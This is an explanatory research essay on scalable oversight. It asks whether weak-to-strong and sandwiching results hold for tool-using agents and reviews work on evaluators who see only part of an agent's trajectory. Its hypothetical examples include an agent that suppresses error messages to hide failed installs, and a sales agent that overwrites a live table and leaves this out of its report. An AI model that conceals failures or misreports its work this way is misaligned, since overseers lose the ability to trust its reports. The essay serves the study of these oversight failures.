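# Do weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching results carry over to tool-using agents?

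## What the original experiments measured and what tool use changes

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors on the task at hand. Developers steer today's language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good work from bad. Many researchers expect that raters will no longer be able to do so as models improve, and they have developed two kinds of experiment that reproduce this problem on a small scale, where someone still knows the right answers. In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers train a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts try to get expert-quality work from a model that knows more than they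 do, and experts then check the result.

Weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments were developed around text, such as exam questions, short stories, chess positions and chatbot replies. Language models now also work as agents, which act over many steps by calling outside programs such as a search engine, a shell or a browser. The person who judges an agent may never see much of what it does. Whether the older findings hold for agents depends first on what the original experiments measured and what their supervisors could see.

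### Weak-to-strong training

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one to stand in for a future system that exceeds human ability.

1. The researchers split a labeled dataset in two, keeping related items (several questions on one passage, for instance) in the same half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of the first half. This model is the weak supervisor.
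2. The weak supervisor labels the second half, which it has not trained on. On the language tasks its labels are probabilities, not a flat yes or no.
3. The researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on these weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This strong ceiling estimates what the large model can do under good supervision.
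5. They score all three models on the same test set, against correct labels, and compute the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means it did worse.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, on recognizing objects in photographs, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that named the right object 56.6 percent of the time. The student was a simple classifier built on top of DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without any labels. It reached 60.7 percent when trained on AlexNet's guesses and 63.7 percent, its ceiling, when trained on correct labels. The gap was therefore 63.7 − 56.6 = 7.1 points, of which the student covered 60.7 − 56.6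 = 4.1, for a PGR of 4.1 / 7.1, or about 0.58. With a larger DINO model, the student scored 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 0.42. PGR fell even though accuracy improved, because the ceiling rose faster than the student's score. PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out, so it is a poor guide to how good the resulting model is.

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The percentages are now dated, but the pattern across task types is still worth knowing.

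On 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and the like, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. A change to the training objective helped further. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, so that the student minimized

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded guess)

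where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one prediction lies from another, and α rises during early training to at most 0.75. The second term rewards the student for standing by its own answer when the weak label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it lifted the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80. The method sets its rounding threshold so that half of each batch comes out as "yes", which the researchers consider practical only where there are few possible labels. In that form it could suit a model that passes or fails an agent's finished work. It does not directly suit a model that has to learn to do the work.

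On chess puzzles, where the student had to produce the best first move, performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language tasks they recovered more. Bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a somewhat larger one, partly reversed this decline.

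In reward modeling, students learned to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred. They usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20. Extra fine-tuning on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percent. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, so its poor result deserves more weight than the good one on sentiment and common sense. The researchers measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant against it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a strong model optimizes for a weak judge's approval.

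"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that a student can surpass its supervisor because the large model already learned the relevant concept in pretraining, and the weak labels merely draw it out. The main risk is that the student also learns to predict its supervisor's mistakes and ends up with the same score. A side experiment with simple classifiers compared weak labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. The student did much better than its supervisor when the errors were random, but gained little when it could reproduce them exactly. What a student learns therefore depends on how regular its supervisor's mistakes are, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. A supervisor who can never see a certain part of the work is likely to make very regular mistakes.

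The basic effect has held up elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, had a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervise an 8-billion-parameter one and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where PGR was meaningful. On four others, all three models were nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. Most of the group's attempts to improve on plain training failed. The confidence loss beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 21 datasets, a margin too small to be statistically convincing. Others have since reached much higher PGRs on particular tasks. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, in which AI agents did the research, reports a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset.

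The weak supervisor always received complete input, which is the important feature of the design for agents, though the papers hardly discuss it. On language tasks the input contained the passage or question together with the proposed answer; in chess, the full list of moves leading to the position; in reward modeling, the whole dialogue and both replies. The student worked from the same material. The supervisor labeled a fixed set of items before the student's training began and never received anything the student produced, so the student could not influence the supervisor's input. Burns and colleagues discuss two differences between their setup and the real problem, both concerning the strong model: future models may be better at imitating human errors, and the test tasks may have appeared in some form in the pretraining data. Their suggestions for future work include complicated generative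 tasks and tests under reinforcement learning, which are closer to an agent's situation.

### Sandwiching

Weak-to-strong training tests how well a model learns from poor judgments, while sandwiching is a way to study how people might make better ones. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than many people could, but did not reliably give it. Cotra suggested placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and finding a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments.

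The proposal came with three examples in which experts train a model and a weaker group then tries to match the result. Expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and the weaker group cannot code. Specialists in economics or physics train a model to answer long questions, and the weaker group knows very little of the field. Bilingual speakers train a translator, and the weaker group knows only one of the two languages. Cotra expected the weaker group to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or summarize relevant papers, or a way of splitting the problem among many people. In all three examples the weaker group lacks knowledge but can see the function, answer or translation.

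*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment to follow the proposal. It describes three roles. Non-expert participants try to get reliable performance out of the model and to satisfy themselves that they have done so. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not apply it reliably. Experts take part only at the end, when they evaluate how well the non-experts did. The experiment relaxed this plan by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts.

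Both tasks were multiple choice. MMLU consists of exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed only five minutes. For each task, five people answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and a different 100 without it. The researchers then excluded one person from each group because those two scored 84 and 89 percent unaided, so they were not weaker than the model.

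| Condition | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY, five minutes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published expert estimate | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone on both tasks, and they beat unaided people by 18 points on one task and 28 on the other. However, only four people took part in each task, and the expert score for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would achieve. The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On MMLU, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54 to 80 percent, while their accuracy was 75 percent. When the pooled vote reached 99 percent confidence,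 the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

On MMLU, participants saw the question, the four choices, a confidence scale and a chat window. The assistant did not receive the question automatically, so participants chose what to tell it. On QuALITY, the full story also appeared at the top of the chat, and participants could scroll through it until the timer ran out. In both tasks, participants saw the correct answer after each submission. A real supervisor of a superhuman system would not have this feedback, but participants probably learned little from it, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

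Participants with a story checked the assistant by asking for a supporting quotation and looking for it in the text. Participants with an exam question had no text to consult, so they asked for definitions, turned each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see whether the assistant would give the same answer again.

### An agent that looks into falling sales

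Agents work differently. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes them as working over many turns, in which they call tools, change the state of their environment and adapt to intermediate results. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program, plus whatever the program returns. A trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the observations it received.

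Suppose a sales director asks an agent why sales fell last quarter. The agent queries the company database and gets back a table of orders. It then writes and runs a script that totals the orders by week and sales channel. Finally, it writes a clear one-page report, with a supporting chart, saying that web sales collapsed in mid-August, most likely because a competitor cut its prices.

The agent's report is also wrong, because web sales did not collapse. The company began recording web orders in a new database table on August 15, and the agent's query read only the old one. The agent's script also deleted rows that looked like duplicates, some of which were genuine orders, and saved the result over the live sales table. The report mentions neither the choice of table nor the deletion.

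Whether a supervisor can catch either fault depends on which parts of the trajectory and its effects the supervisor can inspect before judging. These parts make up the supervisor's view, and four such views matter for the evidence on agents.

| View | What the supervisor inspects | The wrong table | The deleted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report-only view | The finished page, including the agent's own account of its method | No trace | No trace |
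| Action log | The query and the script as the agent sent them, without what came back | The query names only the old table | The script contains an instruction to overwrite |
| Full trajectory | Every request and every response | Web orders stop abruptly on August 15 in the returned rows | The instruction, and the database's confirmation |
| State check | The database and files before and after, independently of the agent's account | No trace, unless the check recounts orders from both tables | The sales table has lost rows |

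The first three views are nested, each adding to the one before. A state check is different because it tests what changed in the world and may not require reading anything the agent wrote. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction using the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say at the end that it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A state check can settle a question like that one, but it helps much less with the director's question, because nobody can look up the correct explanation for a fall in sales in a database. It also covers only what its author thought to test.

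The report-only view has another weakness that was absent from the experiments of Burns and colleagues, where the supervisor labeled a fixed dataset. Here the supervisor judges the agent by a report the agent wrote. If training rewards the agent for approval of that report, the agent can earn the reward by investigating better or by writing more convincingly. Bowman's participants also judged text from the model, but when they had a story on the screen, they could check the text against a source the model had not written.

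### Lacking skill and lacking sight

A supervisor can fail to notice the wrong table through a lack of skill or a lack of sight. The sales director may lack the skill to read a database query, in which case seeing the whole trajectory would do her little good. Or she may be able to read the query but never receive it, which is a lack of sight. An experienced data analyst who sees only the report has the same problem. She may be suspicious of such a sudden drop, but she cannot tell which table the agent queried.

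The two problems also have different remedies. Explanations, critiques and advice from a second model can make up for a supervisor's lack of skill, and scalable oversight research has mostly studied these. They help less when the supervisor can't see enough of the agent's work, unless the adviser can see more of it. Logs, recordings and independent checks make more of the work visible, but they also require more skill and time from the supervisor. The full trajectory in the sales example could include thousands of rows, and a person with all of it on screen and an hour to spare may take in only a small part.

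The original experiments did not vary lack of skill and lack of sight independently. Weak-to-strong experiments varied skill across an enormous range and kept sight complete. Bowman's MMLU participants lacked knowledge. His QuALITY participants could have answered the questions given time to read, so their handicap was closer to a lack of sight. It was a mild one, because they could scroll to any sentence of the story. The gain was 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, but this doesn't show that missing sight is easier to make up for, because the tasks used different questions and different people. A supervisor with the report-only view also has no full text to consult, as the QuALITY participants did.

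In the discussion under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one commenter recommended taking people who could solve the task and either giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. Either method works if the experiment only needs a supervisor weaker than the model. Later text experiments withheld information by holding debates about passages the judge couldn't see, but they hid a document rather than the model's own conduct.

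Tool use can also make a model's work easier to see. When a chat model answers an exam question from memory, nobody can open the source it relied on. An agent that looks the answer up leaves a record of its search and the page it found. Another commenter in the same thread thought that having a model work through recorded searches its overseer can read would be a step in the right direction. In the sales example, the agent's mistake appeared in plain text in its query. Whether tool calls make supervision easier or harder than it is with a chat model depends a good deal on who receives the record and whether they can read it.

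What graders can see also affects the measurement, because PGR is only as accurate as the labels on the test set. If graders in an agent experiment see only the final reports, a student that has learned to write persuasively could score close to the ceiling while querying the wrong table every time. EleutherAI concluded from its text experiments that even a favorable result needs to be checked against a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. With agents, that signal must come from something other than the agent's own account.

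The evidence needs to answer two questions. If a supervisor's skill stays the same but they see only the report instead of the full trajectory, does a strong student trained on their judgments still do the work better than they could, or does it learn to produce better reports? And can a non-expert working with a capable agent still come close to expert judgment when the evidence that would expose a mistake is in a tool call they haven't been shown?

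## Theory: what a student learns from a supervisor who sees only part of the work

An agent judged by its reports may learn to do better work or to write better reports. If feedback is unlimited and training finds the best possible behavior, the agent provably learns to produce whatever looks best to its supervisor. Real training differs from this ideal, and theories of weak-to-strong generalization give some reasons to expect a better result.

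### Judging from partial evidence

Mathematical work on reinforcement learning from human feedback usually assumes that evaluators see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when they don't. Its practical example is ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages it read. OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on user feedback.

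The evaluator in this model is a weak supervisor whose only weakness is seeing just part of the agent's environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, which covers every file, table and running program. One run of the agent is a sequence of states, and the true return G is the total value the evaluator would place on that sequence if they could see all of it. They receive only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. From the observations they form a belief B, which assigns a probability to every sequence of states that could have produced them. They score the run by averaging G over those sequences, weighted by B.

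Evaluators usually compare runs instead of scoring them, so the model turns scores into choices:

P(run 1 preferred to run 2) = σ(β × (score 1 − score 2))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run with the higher score. With β = 1, a run that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of their comparisons. Despite the evaluator's mistakes in the other 27 percent, a training algorithm with enough comparisons can infer the one-point difference from the win rate. It can therefore learn G from an evaluator who sees everything, except for a constant added to every run's score, which doesn't change which behavior is best.

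When the evaluator sees only part of the run, standard training makes the same calculation but treats each preference as a verdict on the whole run. It recovers an apparent return:

G_obs(run) = the average of G over everything the evaluator thinks may have happened, given what that run let them see

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training favors the policy with the highest J_obs if a given state always produces the same observation. Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model, has the same problem.

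The director sees only the one-page report from the agent that looked into falling sales. If a run that deleted genuine orders and a run that left the sales table alone end in the same report, they have the same G_obs, and comparing more such reports cannot tell them apart.

Better judgment cannot always make up for information the evaluator lacks. In a small example from the paper, an agent chooses between actions a, b and c. Action a leads to an outcome the evaluator can recognize. Actions b and c lead to different outcomes that look identical to the evaluator, except that c occasionally ends in a's outcome. Suppose c is the best choice. If the evaluator prefers the identical-looking outcomes to a's, training picks b, because b never ends in a's outcome. If the evaluator prefers a's outcome, training picks a, so no pattern of preferences puts c ahead.

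### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator with a partial view of a run can rate it too high or too low. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero when the difference goes the other way. Lang and colleagues average these errors over the runs a policy produces and define two faults, each relative to a reference policy.

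- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its J_obs is higher too.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its J is lower too. It gives the evaluator a truer picture, but at the expense of the work. The paper's illustration is a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have done, and leaves no time to discuss next steps.

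Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The faults can involve things outside the agent's control. In one of the paper's examples, training favors a policy that conceals bad starting conditions and accepts a loss to reveal good ones.

Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs. If each state always produces the same observation, the policy that only looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

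average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, which means overestimation rises or underestimation falls. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is called overjustification.

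The theorem does not quantify how much value the agent sacrifices, and it does not apply when the best policy is also the one that looks best.

### A worked example: installing software

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. It loses a further r points if it hides a failure this way, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

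If the log shows that the drivers were installed but has no entry for CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let p be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds, and p_H the probability of a hidden failure that the evaluator assigns after seeing such a log.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return J | Apparent return J_obs |
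|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| installs CUDA and logs any error | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) |
| installs CUDA and hides any error | 11 − (1 − p)(15 + r) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + p_H(5 + r)) |

Lang and colleagues simulated two settings of this example, both with r = 1. The formulas give these values:

| Policy | J, if p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5 | J_obs, same case | J, if p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9 | J_obs, same case |
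|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When p and p_H are both 0.5, the agent should install CUDA and log any error. Hiding errors is worth half a point less than logging them but looks a full point better to the evaluator, so training selects it, an outcome called deceptive inflation. At any success rate below 100 percent, hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). That threshold is about 0.83 here, so an evaluator who suspects concealment three times out of four still teaches the agent to conceal.

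When p is 0.1 and p_H is 0.9, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the evaluator mistakes the resulting log for a hidden failure, so training selects a policy that tries to install CUDA, usually fails, and logs the error so the evaluator can see that nothing was hidden. This is overjustification. It lowers the score by 3.5 points per run even though the evaluator never overestimates the agent, so a check for whether supervisors overrate an agent would miss it.

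Too much trust also causes problems. In a companion example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a numerical package. By default, the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves that the installation succeeded but lowers its score by r points because the evaluator doesn't want to see it. Let p_D be the evaluator's confidence that NumPy is installed when the log doesn't mention it. If p_D is above (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, training selects a policy that skips NumPy and still gets most of the credit. Below that threshold, training selects a policy that requests the detailed log.

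The researchers checked these thresholds with a simulated evaluator. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for pairs of runs, then computed the best policy under that reward model. In the CUDA example, the agent's behavior changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so with four exceptions. The simulations confirm that the algebra describes the training algorithm, but they involved no people or language models, so they don't show how often real evaluators hold such beliefs.

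### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

A trainer who knew what the evaluator believed could avoid treating each preference as a verdict on things the evaluator never saw. The trainer would look for a return function that reproduces the evaluator's choices once it has passed through the evaluator's beliefs. According to Theorem 5.2, the return functions that do so are exactly those of the form

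G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation, and it must be a sum of values attached to individual states. In the paper's notation, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. If zero is the only such function, the feedback determines the true return. If there are others, no amount of data can rule them out.

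In the CUDA example, the feedback leaves the true values ambiguous even if the trainer knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, and the true value of success is 10 in either case. Values of 110 with error messages off and −90 with them on also average 10, so they would produce exactly the same feedback. A trainer who settled on those values would build an agent that hides its errors.

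The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The trainer can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs that have only one explanation. If the trainer also knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can then work out the value of a silent success from the score for a silent log.

In the simulations, standard training chose a suboptimal policy in four cases, and training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. In the fourth case, the CUDA example with p and p_H at 0.5, the agent kept hiding errors. Another example in the paper shows that a return function consistent with all the feedback can lead to a worse policy than standard training.

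The beliefs don't have to be exactly right. If there is no ambiguity, Theorem 5.4 guarantees that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can list a probability for every possible sequence of computer states, and no evaluator thinks in those terms.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code has a security vulnerability. In a given run, each feature has a true strength and a strength the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator also places a value on each feature. Their score is the sum of these values weighted by the believed strengths, while the true return uses the true strengths. A trainer who has the scores and the believed strengths can try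 to solve for the values and then apply them to the true strengths.

In one of their examples, the evaluator reads four blocks of code in full but misses a vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator believes that none of the blocks has a vulnerability, so the scores don't show how much the evaluator would mind one. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits the feedback as well as the true return function does.

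Adding a fifth block, whose vulnerability the evaluator notices, solves the problem even though they still miss the other one. Suppose they give this block a score of −4 and the block with the unnoticed vulnerability, which is otherwise the same, a score of 1. A vulnerability must then lower the score by 5 points. The trainer knows that both blocks have one, and can correct the second score from 1 to −4.

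Theorem 2.11 generalizes this example. No ambiguity remains if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes they saw in various observations. This condition requires the evaluator to sometimes detect each kind of fault that can occur. The evaluator in the coding example saw all the code but lacked skill, and the same equations apply when an evaluator cannot see all of the work. A supervisor who only reads reports cannot convey how bad it is to overwrite the sales table. One who also inspects a few full trajectories might be able to, provided the trainer can recognize an overwritten table in the other runs and knows that the supervisor missed it.

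Lang and Forré propose that capable language models could supply that knowledge. Under their Theorem 3.2, the trainer's model of the evaluator must be able to express whatever the evaluator might value and the feedback that would result, and must leave no ambiguity of its own, but it need not match the evaluator's concepts. In practice, one network would read what the evaluator saw, and another would read the full run. The trainer would use the evaluator's scores to fit a linear scoring rule to the first network's internal activations, then apply the same rule to the second network's.

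For the sales agent, this would mean using the reports the director read to learn what she values, then scoring complete trajectories by those values. Standard training assigns her scores directly to the trajectories, so it also rewards whatever the reports left out.

The network that reads the report must share the director's blind spots, because a strong model might well judge the report suspiciously neat when the director would not. Lang and Forré suggest using the same model for both jobs where information is simply missing, and otherwise prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version. They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

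### Random mistakes and blind spots

Students in weak-to-strong experiments often outperform their supervisors without anyone modeling the supervisors' beliefs. This is compatible with Lang and colleagues' results because their evaluator's random mistakes in choosing between runs average out, while those caused by what the evaluator cannot see do not.

Two hypothetical supervisors each label 1,000 agent runs as "approve" or "reject". The careless supervisor sees everything but gives the wrong label at random 10 percent of the time. The blind supervisor correctly judges everything it sees but approves every failure it cannot see.

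| Kind of run | Number of runs | Approved by the careless supervisor | Approved by the blind supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 800 | 90% | 100% |
| Failure in view | 100 | 10% | 0% |
| Failure out of view | 100 | 10% | 100% |

Both supervisors mislabel 100 runs, so both are 90 percent accurate. If a student trained on either set of labels can tell the three kinds of run apart, it minimizes its training loss by predicting, for each kind, the share that the supervisor approved. When these predictions are rounded to yes or no, the careless supervisor's student is right about every run, while the blind supervisor's student is right about 90 percent, like its supervisor. If the strong ceiling is 100 percent, PGR is 1 for the careless supervisor and 0 for the blind one, and more labels of the same kind won't change that.

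The blind supervisor's errors also can't be detected by checking its labels for consistency. The careless supervisor sometimes approves one run and rejects another just like it, which exposes the noise. But the blind supervisor is perfectly consistent, and a second supervisor with the same view would agree with every label. If graders all worked from the report, high agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct.

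If the full trajectory is also hidden from the student, so that it reads only reports, it cannot learn a special rule for hidden failures, but it also cannot distinguish them from successes. It therefore gives both the same score, and an agent trained on those scores gets the same reward for a hidden failure as for a success.

Burns and colleagues' side experiment with simple classifiers showed the same contrast. Their main experiments with language models were more encouraging, because larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But those mistakes came from a small model misunderstanding text that both models could read in full, and they were probably irregular and hard to copy. When a supervisor sees only part of the trajectory, its mistakes follow a much simpler rule. To copy them, a student that sees the full trajectory only has to check whether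 the evidence of failure appears in the part the supervisor sees.

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization also treat systematic mistakes as the limiting factor. In Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the correct concept is a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the supervisor's concept is a different direction that partly agrees with it. Pretraining gives the student a starting direction. From a random start, with the hard concepts and limited data the theory assumes, the student learns essentially nothing even from correct labels. From a start close enough to the correct direction, training on weak labels pulls the student toward the truth with a strength of at least

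μd² − φd

where d is the student's distance from the truth, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull it in, and φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's systematic bias can distort the training signal. The expression is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. The theory therefore guarantees a pull toward the truth until the student comes within that distance, but not beyond it. Random noise doesn't count toward φ, because φ describes the average over all possible data. A blind spot does, however many labels the supervisor provides.

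Yao and colleagues calculate that the region where the guarantee holds extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, depending on the form of the model, though in simulations starting points as far as about 50 degrees away could still work. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, and found that gains over the weak supervisor appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. Pretraining may not be the only source of such gains, since they acknowledge other theoretical work in which gains come from regularization or the student's architecture.

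Some of the other theories that Yao and colleagues survey explain the gains as error correction. In these theories, a student that treats similar cases alike will overrule a wrong label if most of the similar cases have correct ones. Whether this helps with a blind spot depends on which cases the student treats as similar. If it groups hidden failures together, they all have the same wrong label, so there are no correct labels to overrule it. But if it groups a run that secretly deleted orders with runs where the supervisor saw a deletion and rejected it, their correct labels may outweigh its wrong one. This again requires the supervisor to see each kind of fault at least some of the time, which Lang and Forré also found in a different way.

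### How far the argument reaches

Lang and colleagues identify a case in which a partial view does no harm. If the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, J_obs equals J for every policy. In the CUDA example, such an evaluator would know that a silent log concealed an error if it came from an agent that hides errors, and that it concealed nothing if it came from an agent that stops after the drivers. With p at 0.5, hiding errors would then score its true value of 3, below open logging at 3.5.

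The researchers consider this assumption unrealistic, and ordinary calibration cannot replace it. An evaluator may know how often last month's agent hid its failures, but further training produces a different agent whose logs look the same. To stay calibrated, the evaluator would need new information about the agent's conduct throughout training, and the logs alone cannot provide it.

Hidden failures may also matter little while they are rare. If CUDA installs successfully 99 percent of the time and r is 1, an agent that hides its errors is worth only 0.01 points less than one that logs them. But failures that are rare at the start can become common, as the NumPy example shows. With the same success rate and r = 1, the threshold for p_D is 0.79. Suppose an evaluator is 90 percent confident that a silent log means NumPy is there. This is too cautious for an agent that always attempts the installation,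 because its silent logs always mean success. Yet training now favors an agent that never attempts it, because skipping NumPy produces a silent log every time, while attempting it produces a visible failure one time in a hundred. The first agent never has a hidden failure, but the agent that training favors has one on every run. Weak-to-strong experiments on a fixed dataset cannot show this effect, because the student doesn't generate the cases its supervisor labels.

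The theory is probably too optimistic about agents because Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They set aside agents that tell people about their own results, such as an asset manager that assures its client the investments are growing when they aren't. A supervisor with the report-only view depends entirely on what the agent says about its results.

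Pretrained knowledge is the best reason to doubt that a student will learn its supervisor's blind spots. Theorem 4.5 concerns the best possible policy after unlimited feedback, so the student's starting point makes no difference there. In real training, which is limited, it can matter. A pretrained model may already have a clear concept of whether software is installed, and may learn to predict the labels from that, even though the labels count a few hidden failures as successes. But its pretraining text also contains a great deal about what people notice and overlook, so it may learn to predict whether the supervisor would approve just as easily. Which rule it adopts probably depends on how many labels distinguish the two and how long training continues. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent away from the first rule more strongly than training on fixed labels does, because an agent that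 follows that rule gives up reward whenever a hidden failure would have been easier than success, and it has many chances to discover this.

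## Text experiments in which the judge could not see the source

Lang and colleagues analyzed mathematically what happens when an evaluator sees only part of the evidence. Several text experiments have put real judges in that position. Experts, either people or language models, read a document and argued about it, and a judge who could not open the document decided which answer was right. The judge was like a supervisor who sees only an agent's report. The important difference is that the experts could show the judge short passages that the system marked as genuine.

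### Three experiments with a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used QuALITY, the same collection of stories as Bowman and colleagues, but did not let the judge read the stories. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one of the answers, while the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. Most debaters came from New York University's competitive debating team. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers intended consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. They also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

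Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories from the judges but used only language models as experts. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. Both people and language models served as judges.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The first two columns of results come from Michael's experiment and the last two from Khan's.

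| Condition | Human judges, human experts | Human judges, GPT-4 experts | Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo experts | Model judges, GPT-4-Turbo experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not measured | not measured | 60 | 48 |
| One adviser | 74 | 80 | 78 | 54 |
| Two debaters | 84 | 78 | 88 | 76 |
| Full text | 92.5 (estimate) | 92.5 (estimate) | at least 89 (estimate) | 92.5 |

Michael's judges had little basis for a verdict before the experts spoke, and in 91 percent of debates they started within five points of even odds. Khan and colleagues also borrowed the PGR formula, using the unaided judge's score as the weak score and the same judge's score with the full text as the ceiling. By that measure, the model judges in the table recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 0.63, of the gap with two debaters, but only 0.13 with one adviser. Nobody trained a student on these verdicts, so the figures measure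 only how well the judges did.

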